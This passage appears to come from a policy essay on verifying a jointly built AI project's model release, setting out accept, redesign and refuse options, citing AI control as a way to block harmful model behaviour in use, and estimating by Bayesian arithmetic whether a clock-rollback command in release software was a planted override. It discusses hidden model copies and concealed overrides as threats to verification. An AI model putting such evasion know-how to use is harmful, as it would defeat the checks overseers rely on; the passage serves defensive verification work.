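| Accept with conditions | A known gap remains, but the recipients can limit the harm | The project meets each condition by a fixed date or loses an agreed benefit |
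| Redesign | Nobody can check one part well enough | The founders replace it with something simpler and repeat every check that depended on it |
| Refuse | The project blocks inspections, destroys evidence or can't account for the weights | The recipients withdraw what they had offered in return for the promise |

The second option resembles what Banerjee and Aarne call AI control, which allows for the possibility that nobody will ever be certain about a model and tries to block harmful behaviour while the model is in use. They consider both this approach and the alternatives underdeveloped. In the running example, the recipients can't rule out spare copies, but they could still accept on condition that the contractor's former staff remain available for interviews and that the recipients run a backup site with enough chips to outmatch any small hidden copy.

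Refusal is the hardest option to use well because it leaves the project in control of the AI. It works only while the recipients can still withhold something the project needs. For example, the treaty could make large chip deliveries from the other founders conditional on acceptance. If the founders postponed the decision until the project had all the chips it needed, they might have to accept whatever it had built.

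### A flaw that could be a mistake or an override

The hardest case is a flaw with an innocent explanation. Suppose the verifier finds a command in the release program that sets the clock back, and the project says its engineers used it for testing and forgot to remove it. This may well be true. Past flaws have included both honest mistakes, such as Debian's weak keys, and deliberate changes, such as the replaced constant in Juniper's firewalls.

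The repair doesn't depend on the answer. The founders remove the command, search for similar ones and repeat the affected checks. Intent matters because a project that planted one override may have planted another. Suppose the recipients thought there was a 20% chance that the project was dishonest, and that they would expect to find a flaw like this in 60% of dishonest projects and 15% of honest ones. The chance that the project is dishonest is now:

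0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50%

If a dishonest project would certainly have planted a second override, the chance that one exists would be 5.7% rather than 1.5% after three more clean, independent checks. Because 5.7% is above the 5% limit, a flaw could change the decision even if nobody can prove it was deliberate.

The verifier should find out who added the command and when, whether that person avoided the usual review, and whether using it requires a secret that only the project has, because the answers can shift the estimate. The founders should treat a flaw that the project discloses promptly much more leniently than one that the verifier has to find, or the project's engineers will learn to keep quiet about honest mistakes.

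Often the evidence won't show whether a flaw was deliberate, and the founders shouldn't wait for proof before acting. They can agree in advance that after a second unexplained flaw in the same part of the mechanism, the project loses the right to build that part, and a team chosen by the recipients rewrites it from the specification. This would cause an honest project some delay and embarrassment, but it would deny a dishonest one its best place to hide an override without anyone having to prove intent.
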